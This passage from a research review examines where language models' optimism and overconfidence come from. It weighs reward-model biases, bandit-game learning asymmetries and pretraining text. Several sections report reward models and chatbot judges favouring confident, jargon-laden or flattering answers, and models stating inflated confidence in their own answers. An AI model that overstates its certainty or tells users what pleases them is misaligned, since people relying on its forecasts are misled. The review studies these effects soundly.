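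Ordinary RLHF had a much smaller effect. Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse, but Llama3-8B's calibration error fell on four of the six sets of questions, mainly because accuracy improved more than confidence rose. Mistral-7B fits their description better, since its error rose on five of the six, though by less than two points each time. Both models were already very overconfident after instruction tuning, so most of their overconfidence must have come from before preference training, which added a little more.

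This may be because ordinary RLHF never included prompts requesting a confidence score from these models, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect those scores. The same could be true of forecasts. If preference data contain few questions like the owner's, any effect on the estimate for her shop has to generalize from answers on other topics.

The corrections reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy, and on a test of general conversation the corrected models scored 8.05 and 7.87, against 8.00 after ordinary RLHF. But they mostly lowered the model's stated confidence and did little to improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. With PPO-C, a right answer on CommonsenseQA got a higher confidence score than a wrong one 58% of the time, about the same as before any preference training. On school maths problems, again without written reasoning,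 the same model was right about 10% of the time and had a calibration error of 80 points.

Leng and colleagues also adapted the correction for DPO. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the adapted version reduced Mistral-7B's calibration error from 29.1 to 10.4 points. Extra training on the same responses without the correction reduced the error to 21.2, so some of the gain came from the additional data.

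### Whether raters want what the reward model rewards

The experiment doesn't show where the reward models got their preference for confidence. The raters are the obvious source, and there is some evidence that stated confidence sways people. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people reasoning questions, showed some of them a language model's answer, and let them revise their own. Seeing the answer alone raised people's overconfidence by 4.2 percentage points. Also seeing the model's confidence brought the increase to 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy. A rater who finds a confident answer more believable would probably also rate it higher, although these participants weren't choosing between two responses.

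A reward model can also exaggerate or misjudge what raters like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the preferences of the models they tested conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, reward models' preferences conflicted with people's more than half the time.

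The training data help to explain the jargon result. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen that one 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the shop example. This may not reflect a liking for jargon, since the responses also differed in other ways. Yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon, the reward models trained on these data favoured it far more than people did. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A slight tendency among raters can therefore grow twice, once when developers fit the reward model and again when they train the chat model against it.

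The flattery result counts against the assumption that raters reward whatever is pleasant to hear. People chose the flattering response only about half the time, and the reward models did much the same. Three chatbots used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. If developers use chatbots like these to label their preference data, training could reward pleasant answers even if people don't prefer them. However, a person who dislikes being flattered may still prefer a cheerful forecast.

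Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the response with the unwanted feature was rejected. The average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had not favoured flattery too much. A developer who corrected for optimism without first checking that the reward favoured it could likewise make a model too pessimistic.

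### How overconfident models are now

Newer models are still overconfident on average, but less uniformly than we would expect if training simply rewarded confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

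The clearest results come from a task in which the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also estimated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth, and Michael and colleagues checked these estimates against US life tables. For a margin of one year, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

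If training had added a fixed amount of confidence to every answer, the models would have been overconfident about the wide margin too. Michael and colleagues think stated confidence changes too little with difficulty, as it does in people, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. They mention RLHF as a possible cause of overconfidence but didn't test it.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the life-expectancy task, their average confidence was 53.5%, and the true probability was 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5%, when the true probability was 52.8%. Since commercial developers generally use RLHF, the reasoning models' result suggests that a model can be well calibrated after preference training, at least on some tasks.

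More recent models still have this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a simple random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy.

The reward for high scores doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models stated up to 26% more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A general habit of writing high numbers wouldn't produce this difference. Preference training might, since it rewards confidence in the model's own responses, but the format of the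 conversation also matters.

### From confidence to hope

All these studies are about confidence, but a model can also be confident that something will fail. Preference training can explain optimism only if it rewards good news in particular, so that a 75% estimate of success scores higher than a 58% estimate because it is more hopeful, not because it sounds more certain.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words such as "love", "freedom" and "hope" scored near the top for some models, and positive words generally scored higher than negative ones. But when the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. The scores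 mostly reflected whether a word suited the question, as they should.

The results gave weak evidence of a lean towards the positive. For the question about the greatest thing, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, while only five showed the reverse pattern for the question about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which response is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models more sensitive at the positive end. This does not directly show optimism in forecasts, because a single word contains no estimate of how likely anything is.

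The researchers also found that reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones, and some still did after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. They suspect that this tendency comes from the pretrained models on which developers build reward models. If people write hopefully about new shops, a reward model could score a hopeful answer higher partly because its wording is common, even if no rater preferred such an answer. The bias would then come from the pretraining text but reach the chat model through the reward used in preference training.

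The sentiment of longer responses also affects reward. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite texts such as film reviews to reverse their sentiment, and measured how the reward changed. Rewriting usually changes other things too, such as correcting typos, so they had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment a second time and compared the two rewrites, which should cancel out the accidental changes. Measured this way, sentiment had a larger effect on reward than a simple comparison of positive and negative texts suggested. A positive film review only expresses an opinion, so the result may not extend to positive forecasts, which can be wrong.

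The same method could test a forecast's tone separately from its content. One pair of rewrites would keep the estimate for the shop at 58% and change only the warmth of the wording. Another would keep the tone and change the estimate to 75%. If only warmth raised the reward, preference training would explain why models sound encouraging, but it could raise their estimates only indirectly, for example because a model is more likely to give a high estimate after writing a cheerful opening.

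### What different rewards predict

Asking separately about survival and closure helps to tell these possibilities apart, as long as some of the shops are more likely to fail than to survive. The table gives invented estimates for two shops with true survival rates of 58% and 40%. Each cell lists the survival estimate first, then the closure estimate.

| What the training rewards | Shop with a 58% chance | Shop with a 40% chance |
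|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% and 42% | 40% and 60% |
| Certainty | 75% and 25% | 20% and 80% |
| High numbers | 66% and 50% | 48% and 68% |
| Hopeful forecasts | 75% and 25% | 57% and 43% |

Only the second shop distinguishes a reward for certainty from a reward for optimism. In a test that includes only ventures with good prospects, overconfidence could therefore look like optimism.

In the start-up study described at the beginning, only 10% of the companies succeeded. An overconfident model that took this rate into account would have predicted success too rarely, but the models predicted it far too often. Overconfidence can explain that result only if the models already leaned towards success before training exaggerated the lean, and the original lean would still need an explanation.

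A reward for high numbers would raise both estimates, which is what a positive Skew measures. Leng and colleagues' experiment can't fully separate this from a reward for certainty, because a higher number on their scale always meant more certainty. The reward models' preference was weaker without the instructions, which suggests that the meaning of the scale mattered, not just the size of the number. Scoring the same responses with a stated chance of being wrong would separate the two explanations, since a reward for certainty would then favour low numbers.

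The third of the four patterns is closest to the averages that Cho and Koshiyama report for GPT-5.4-mini, which were above 50% for both good and bad outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits none of the four patterns, because both of its averages were below 50%. If preference training produced both results, the two developers must have rewarded quite different ways of answering.

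## The view that the asymmetry is a good way to learn from rewards

Training could favour asymmetric updating even if nobody prefers hopeful answers, because updating this way earns more reward in some tasks. Most of the evidence comes from slot-machine games, in which a language model learns from its own wins and losses.

### Two learning rates

*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) adapted three of these games from experiments with people. In the simplest, a model makes 24 visits to each of four imaginary casinos, in random order. Every casino has two machines, and each play pays either $0.50 or nothing. In one casino both machines pay 25% of the time, and in another both pay 75% of the time. The other two casinos each have one machine of each kind. The model isn't given these figures. On each visit, it reads a list of its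 past plays and what they paid, then picks a machine. Its weights never change, so anything it learns comes from the list.

The choices don't directly show how the model learns, so Schubert and colleagues fitted a standard formula from psychology, the Rescorla–Wagner model. It assumes that the learner keeps an estimated value V for each machine and corrects it after every play:

new V = V + α × (reward − V).

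The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when a machine pays more than expected and negative when it pays less. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that the learner corrects. In the two-rate version, α⁺ applies to positive errors and α⁻ to negative ones. Another formula turns the values into choices:

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))).

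The larger β is, the more consistently the learner picks the machine it values more. Fitting means searching for the values of α⁺, α⁻ and β that best explain the model's choices.

For Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model, 50 runs of the game gave average learning rates of 0.86 for positive errors and 0.08 for negative ones. The two-rate formula explained the model's choices much better than a single-rate formula, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. In an earlier draft, Schubert and colleagues called the model Claude 1.3 and reported rates of 0.87 and 0.10.

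Suppose a learner with the published rates values a machine at $0.25 and wins $0.50. The error is $0.25, and the value rises by 86% of that, to about $0.47. If the next play pays nothing, the value falls by only 8%, to $0.43. Over many plays, the value settles around the point where the average rise from wins equals the average fall from losses. For a machine that pays r with probability p, this gives

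average V = p·α⁺·r ÷ (p·α⁺ + (1 − p)·α⁻).

With equal rates, the average is p × r, which is the correct value. The table shows what happens with Claude's rates.

| How often the machine pays | True value per play | Average learned value | Value as if it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | $0.125 | $0.39 | 78% of the time |
| 50% of the time | $0.25 | $0.46 | 91% of the time |
| 75% of the time | $0.375 | $0.48 | 97% of the time |

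The draft's rates give much the same result, with the 50% machine valued at $0.45. Claude was very optimistic by this measure, but it still improved with practice. The reward it missed by not choosing the better machine fell from about 9 cents on the first visit to 5 cents on the last. In 2017, Lefebvre and colleagues found a similar but weaker asymmetry in people playing the original version of the game.

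### The machine not chosen and the other player

In another game, half the casinos also showed what the other machine would have paid. Claude again learned more from positive errors about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from negative errors about the machine it had turned down.

This makes "optimism" a slightly misleading name for the asymmetry. A win on the machine Claude didn't choose means there is more money to be had, but it also suggests that Claude chose badly. Claude gave more weight to results that suggested it had chosen well. Schubert and colleagues could therefore replace the four learning rates with two, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that counted against it, and this simpler version fitted better. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias.

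The last game tested whether it mattered who was playing. In half of the casinos, Claude made 40 plays of its own and also read the results of 40 plays by "someone else", whose winnings didn't count towards Claude's total. For its own plays, the learning rates were 0.36 after positive errors and 0.08 after negative ones. For the other player's results, a single rate described Claude's learning best, which suggests that it treated good and bad results alike. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry itself, because the version with a single rate for the other player had an average probability of 78% against a version with two. The comparison also penalizes extra parameters, so it could miss a small difference.

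Claude's rate for positive errors was also less than half its rate in the first game, so these rates describe how Claude behaved in a particular game rather than a fixed trait.

In 2020, Chambon and colleagues found the same reversal and the same lack of asymmetry in people, using the experiments that Schubert and colleagues later adapted. Claude was trained on a great deal of human writing, so the resemblance could come from that text. It could also come from people and models facing the same problem, which the asymmetry helps to solve.

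### Networks trained only to earn rewards

To separate these possibilities, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, only on slot-machine games. At the start of each training game, they set each machine's chance of paying out at random between 0% and 100%. The network received its last choice, the resulting reward and a few facts such as which casino it was in. After each game, the researchers adjusted its weights to increase the total reward. After training, they froze the weights and had the networks play the same three games as Claude.

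The networks earned more than either Claude or people, and their choices showed all three patterns. They gave more weight to positive errors for the chosen machine, more weight to negative errors for the other machine, and equal weight to both when they had no control over the choice. This is the best evidence for the reward-learning explanation, because the networks were never trained on human text or raters' preferences, which shows that training for reward alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

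Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is rational in these games. That doesn't quite follow, because an ideal learner in the same games would give wins and losses equal weight when updating its beliefs. If every probability of winning is equally likely at first, the best estimate of that probability after w wins in n plays is (w + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After three wins in six plays, the estimate is 50%. Another win would raise it to 55.6%, and another loss would lower it to 44.4%. In general, the learner corrects the same share of the error, 1 ÷ (n + 3), whether the error is positive or negative.

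Networks trained in this way are supposed to approximate the ideal learner, so the unequal rates may describe their choices better than their beliefs. The ideal learner corrects a third of its error after the first play but only a 27th after the 25th, so it reacts strongly at the start and later ignores most single losses. A formula with constant rates can't represent this change, but it might come closest with a high rate for wins and a low one for losses. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process could explain the fitted rates. They suggest disabling the neurons that encode negative errors in a language model, or swapping their activity with that of neurons for positive errors, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the two-rate account predicts.

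### When unequal rates pay

Whether an asymmetry helps is easier to work out for simple learners that really do have two constant learning rates. It depends on how often the machines pay. The table shows how often each machine would seem to pay, based on the formula for the average learned value.

| Learner | Machines that pay 10% and 20% of the time | Machines that pay 80% and 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
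| Equal rates | 10% and 20% | 80% and 90% |
| α⁺ four times α⁻ | 31% and 50% | 94% and 97% |
| α⁻ four times α⁺ | 3% and 6% | 50% and 69% |

The optimist overestimates the gap between the two poor machines, which makes the better one easier to pick. The pessimist has the same advantage with the two good machines. Schubert and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which optimism also worked best when rewards were rare and pessimism when they were common.

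If two machines pay 25% and 75% of the time, any asymmetry shrinks the long-run gap between their learned values. It could still help by keeping a learner from leaving the better machine after an unlucky loss, but it can also keep the learner on the worse one. With Claude's learning rates, a machine whose value starts at $0.25 and that pays on its first play would have to lose eight times in a row before its value fell below that of an untried machine. With both rates at 0.5, one loss would be enough.

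Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, used simulated evolution to test which effect matters more. They created populations of 1,000 learners with different learning rates, and each learner made 160 choices between pairs of options. The 5% that chose the better option least often left no descendants, the top 5% left two each, and the rest left one. They compared the surviving learning rates after 200 generations and repeated the process 100 times for each environment.

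In six of the seven environments where the chances of reward stayed fixed, the survivors learned more from positive errors every time. One of these environments had options that gave rewards 25% and 75% of the time, so the benefits of persistence seem to outweigh the danger there. The exception was the richest environment, where the options gave rewards 45% and 95% of the time and evolution favoured pessimists in 64% of the repetitions. Hoxha and colleagues explain that it is usually better to learn more from whichever outcome is rarer.

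This supports the claim that optimism can increase rewards, and it suggests a way to test whether language models are optimistic for that reason. A model that had learned when the asymmetry helps should lose it, or become pessimistic, where wins are common. In Schubert and colleagues' second and third games, half of the casinos were rich, with machines that paid out 60% and 90% of the time, and half were poor, with machines that paid out 10% and 40% of the time. Fitting the learning rates separately for rich and poor casinos would be a simple check, but they report only combined rates. Their results therefore don't show whether language models keep the asymmetry where it reduces their winnings.

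Research on a different bias shows that a habit can help in one setting and do harm in another. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, taught four models the values of slot machines in fixed groups, mostly pairs, then asked them to choose between new pairings. People often judge an option by how it compared with the others in its original group, and the models tended to do the same. When the prompt stated which machine in each group had paid more, the models chose correctly 81.5% of the time during training, up from 74.6% when it did not. But their accuracy on the new pairings fell from 77.1% to 73.4%.

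### The asymmetry in other models

Claude 1.2 was not unusual for its time. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models seven psychological tasks, including a version of the first slot-machine game. Of the seven best-known models, all but Google's text-bison showed a very strong asymmetry. The six included GPT-4 and two versions of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, one with chat training and one without.

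Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that models trained with RLHF behaved more like people. Across ten measures of behaviour, their average distance from human results was 11.7% smaller than for other models. This figure combines the asymmetry with unrelated traits such as patience and willingness to take risks, so it doesn't show that RLHF makes the asymmetry more human. People's asymmetry is weaker than most models', so most models would become less optimistic if their asymmetry became more humanlike.

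In Llama 2, chat training seems to have had the opposite effect. Schubert and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models before and after chat training and found the asymmetry in all four. Chat training increased the difference between α⁺ and α⁻ by about 0.21, and the difference was about 0.27 smaller in the larger models than in the smaller ones. The researchers attribute the increase to RLHF, but the chat models had also had instruction tuning. Four models from one family also can't show whether other models would change in the same way.

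The asymmetry in the pretrained versions is a problem for the reward-learning explanation. Their developers trained them to predict text, not to earn rewards, so they can't be following a rule directly because it earns more reward. The small transformers show that reward training can produce the asymmetry, but pretrained Llama 2 must have acquired it in some other way. The pretrained versions may have picked it up from writing by and about people who learn this way. They may also just tend to continue patterns, so that a list full of plays on machine B makes "B" a likely next word.

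### A habit of repeating choices

The main objection to the two-rate model is also based on a tendency to repeat choices. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, point out that a learner that tends to repeat choices regardless of the outcome can seem to have unequal learning rates even when its rates are equal. If the fitted formula has no term for repetition, the effect of repetition is absorbed into the estimated learning rates.

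To see how, suppose a learner has equal rates of 0.3 and values two machines at $0.25 each. It plays B and loses, so B's value falls to $0.175. If β is 10, the choice formula gives a 32% chance that it will play B again. Now suppose it also has a habit of repeating itself, which Hoxha and colleagues represent with an extra term:

P(choose B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_B − V_A) − φ(C_B − C_A))).

C for a machine rises each time the learner chooses that machine and decays each time it doesn't, and φ is the strength of the habit. If the term φ(C_B − C_A) equals 1, the chance of playing B again rises to 56%. A researcher who left out this term would see the learner stay more often than not after a loss and conclude that losses barely affect it. Without the term, even a learning rate of zero for losses would raise the chance only to 50%. After a win, the learner would probably have stayed even without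 the habit, so the researcher would have no reason to think it ignores wins.

The same habit could explain the other two patterns in Claude's choices. Someone who stays with one machine even when the other is paying seems to ignore the other machine's wins. And if another person made the choice, the learner has no choice of its own to repeat, so the habit shouldn't affect how it seems to learn from the result. Schubert and colleagues compared formulas with different numbers of learning rates, but none included repetition, so their results can't show how much of Claude's asymmetry was a difference in learning.

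In people, the asymmetry seems to be at least partly real. Hoxha and colleagues cite an analysis of nine sets of human data that found evidence of both unequal learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices. Their simulations suggest that the two differ in usefulness. In the environment with options that paid 25% and 75% of the time, evolution from random starting values favoured the optimistic asymmetry in every run, but repetition in only 36% of runs. The balance can vary between tasks, however. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* compares the same kinds of formula using people's choices between avatars, and attributes their pursuit of the less responsive avatars to repetition.

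Newer language models repeat their choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek search for gold on two planets 100 times per run. In one condition, each planet yielded gold 25% of the time. People in an earlier study had divided their choices about equally in this condition, but with the least random settings, Gemini and DeepSeek switched planets after only 3% of their losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of these runs, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time.

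The models did well when planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, averaging up to 74 wins in 100. But they almost always tried X first, and X was always the better planet, so sticking with their first choice was bound to score well. Wang and colleagues fitted only one learning rate, so they didn't test for the asymmetry. They could explain most of the rigid behaviour by slow learning combined with very consistent choices, and they propose adding repetition to the formula next.

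Repetition was also common in models from late 2026. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash on interactive psychological tasks, using several kinds of memory for earlier rounds. In a game about finding the right door in a castle, GPT and DeepSeek with most kinds of memory repeated a rewarded first choice 81% to 99% of the time, even when the goal had reversed, while people did so 25% of the time.

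Results still mattered in some tasks. In a card-gambling game, the agents switched decks after 0% to 32% of net wins, depending on the model and its memory, and after 29% to 98% of net losses. A habit unaffected by results wouldn't produce this difference. Cao and colleagues didn't estimate separate learning rates either, so neither study shows whether the asymmetry in Claude 1.2 and Llama 2 persists in current models.

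A replication should fit unequal learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable way to represent repetition, using a fitted bonus for the previous action. Researchers could also ask the model directly how often a machine has paid. If the fitted rates describe how the model estimates payouts, a model with Claude's rates should answer about 91% for a machine that has paid half the time. If the answer is 50% but the model keeps playing after losses, the asymmetry is in how it chooses.

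### From slot machines to forecasts

Even a real learning asymmetry wouldn't necessarily make a model's forecasts optimistic, because choosing well requires only a correct ranking of the options, while forecasting well requires accurate probabilities. With Claude's learning rates, a learner would estimate that machines paying out 25% and 75% of the time pay out 78% and 97% of the time. Both estimates are far too high, but their order is right, so the learner can still pick the better machine.

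The first figure would be a very poor forecast. Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For an event that happens 25% of the time, a forecast of 25% scores 0.19 on average, and a forecast of 78% scores 0.47. Training for accurate forecasts could therefore remove a rule that training favours because it leads to good choices.

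The explanation is also harder to extend to forecasts, because Claude's asymmetry seemed to disappear when someone else was playing, and most of the forecasts discussed so far concern other people's plans. In OptimismBench, models have to answer as outside observers, without making choices or receiving rewards. If they learned as they did in the casinos, they should treat good and bad news about a stranger's shop alike.

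One result from OptimismBench looks like asymmetric updating. When Cho and Koshiyama added a sentence of good news to their scenarios, the models' estimates moved more than when they added a sentence of bad news. But nobody had checked that the two sentences were equally informative, so the good news may have been stronger evidence. A fairer test would give a model a series of equally informative good and bad reports about the same shop, in varying order, and compare the changes in its estimates with those that Bayes' rule requires.

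The reward-learning explanation is more plausible for models that act on their own decisions. Suppose an AI agent runs the shop and chooses a supplier whose first delivery arrives early. If the agent learns as Claude did in the casinos, it may not switch even after several late deliveries. It might also overestimate the chance that the next delivery will be on time, because it chose the supplier itself. Schubert and colleagues tested only artificial games and say that the pattern may not hold in more natural settings.

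## Whether the bias comes from pretraining text or from later training

Pretrained Llama 2 models showed the slot-machine asymmetry before any chat training, so pretraining text alone can produce something that looks like optimism. Hopeful forecasts could also come from pretraining text. If they do, pretrained models should already make them.

### Positive words in human text

People use positive words more than negative ones. Boucher and Osgood presented evidence for this in 1969 and called it the Pollyanna hypothesis, as *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* recounts. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) tested it on a much larger scale by having people rate 100,000 words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages. The words leaned positive in every language. Rare words were about as positive as common ones, and a word's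 emotional rating stayed much the same in translation.

A model that predicts text should pick up any such lean. Suppose that 70% of sentences about a shop's fifth year go on to say that it is still open and 30% say that it has closed, although only 58% of shops survive that long. If the model gives "open" a probability of q, its average loss on these sentences is

loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

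The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.611, compared with 0.642 at the accurate figure of 0.58. Training would therefore push a model with accurate information towards the inflated number.

This argument holds only if people write about good outcomes too often, and Dodds and colleagues measured something slightly different. Their raters scored each word on its own, so "success" counted as positive even if it came from the sentence "The shop was not a success." An owner who describes her hopes for a shop and then its closure may use more positive words than negative ones. Dodds and colleagues also said that language as a whole leans positive, but not every text does. A model's pretraining text presumably includes gloomy articles about how many small businesses fail, as well as cheerful ones about people who opened a bakery.

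The lean in pretraining text may be more toward safety than pleasantness. *Ousiometrics* describes a "safety bias" in several large collections of text, using a scheme based on power, danger and structure. Such text might teach a model to underestimate misfortunes more than to overestimate successes, but nobody has shown either effect on forecasts.

Dodds and colleagues found that some collections of text were more positive than others, so a model that absorbed the positivity of each language's pretraining text should give different answers in different languages. Cho and Koshiyama put the OptimismBench scenarios to 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The average Skew ran from +6.5 in Korean to +8.1 in Russian, according to their table, although their text gives a range of +5.0 to +6.4. Scores varied more between models than between languages, with a standard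 deviation of 7.2 points between models answering in the same language and 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative score in all six languages, and GLM-4.7-flash had a high positive score in all six. The largest exception was Mistral Small, which scored +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models don't inherit the differences in positivity between languages. That seems right for Skew, but it is weak evidence against inheritance in general. A model learns from many languages at once and could develop a single habit that it applies to all of them. Skew also doesn't measure a preference for good outcomes, so a model could have learned such a preference from hopeful writing and still score zero.

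### Swapping the instruction data

Researchers have tested the origins of other biases more directly, and one group has emphasized pretraining and later training at different times. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared pretrained models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, and in one case RLHF as well. They looked for three human biases. The decoy effect occurs when someone who would have bought a $130 phone chooses a better one for $350 once a shop adds a $438 phone that is no better than the $350 one. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure win over a gamble that is worth more on average. Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion sounds true.

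The researchers found that the later training either introduced these biases or strengthened existing ones. But they had to score the two kinds of model differently. The tuned models wrote their choice. The pretrained models tended to generate more questions instead of an answer, so the researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each possible answer, and corrected for answers it favoured anyway. Some of the difference between the models could come from the scoring.

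Three of the same researchers later attributed the bias mostly to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. This produced twelve models.

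They then scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model playing a manager what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The second version began by asking whether the manager intended to allocate more than 74%. A score of 1 means the extra wording had the largest possible effect in the direction typical of humans, −1 means it had the largest possible effect in the opposite direction, and 0 means it had no consistent effect.

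A model's 32 scores can serve as the coordinates of a point, and models with similar biases will then lie close together. To see what the neighbours had in common, the researchers grouped the points first by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b).

Here, a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The score, averaged over all the models, is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

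Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models from the same pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, and models from different ones were 1.33 apart. Sharing a pretrained model reduced the distance by about 11%, compared with about 4% for sharing instruction data.

OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the text. The researchers got a similar result with six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. Those two pretrained models are the same size and have much the same design, so architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although six models is a very small sample.

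The averages for individual biases are more informative about optimism. The table gives four of them, each taken over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | +0.28 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
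| Optimism bias | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The most careful experiment on where models' biases come from, by Itzhak and colleagues, found that framing and belief bias clearly follow the pretrained model, but it detected no optimism bias to trace. They calculated that a score within 0.088 of zero could be noise, and the optimism scores of all twelve models fall inside that range. The planning fallacy, which means underestimating how long a task will take, also averaged close to zero in every combination. Either these fairly old models were not optimistic or the test failed to detect their optimism.

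Negativity bias, which means giving too much weight to bad news, seems to depend on the instruction data, unlike most of the other biases. Both models had negative scores after training on Tulu-2 and positive scores after training on Flan. This could be chance, because scores varied widely between seeds. OLMo trained on Tulu-2, for example, ranged from −0.68 to +0.10.

The experiment also leaves out preference training, so it can't show whether a reward that favours hopeful answers would override what a model learned from text. Testing that would require swapping preference data between models in the same way.

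The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. On belief bias with valid arguments, pretrained OLMo scored +0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After the further training their developers originally gave them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50, so later training brought the bias out, as the 2024 study found. But when the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. Something in the pretrained models had influenced the direction of the bias, even though their own scores did not show it.

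### Eleven models before and after post-training

OptimismBench compares models before and after all post-training, including any preference training. Cho and Koshiyama gave its 60 scenarios to eleven chat models and to the pretrained model behind each one. The last column of the table shows how often the pretrained model gave a usable answer.

| Model | Skew, pretrained | Skew, chat | Change | Usable answers |
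|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | 91% or more |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | 91% or more |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | about 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | about 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | 91% or more |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | 91% or more |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | 91% or more |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | 91% or more |
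| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | 91% or more |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | 91% or more |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

Post-training raised Skew in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points. The pretrained models' scores average about −1.5, with six positive and five negative. They should all be positive if every model had inherited a high Skew from human text. The chat models average about +7, mostly because of Llama and Gemma.

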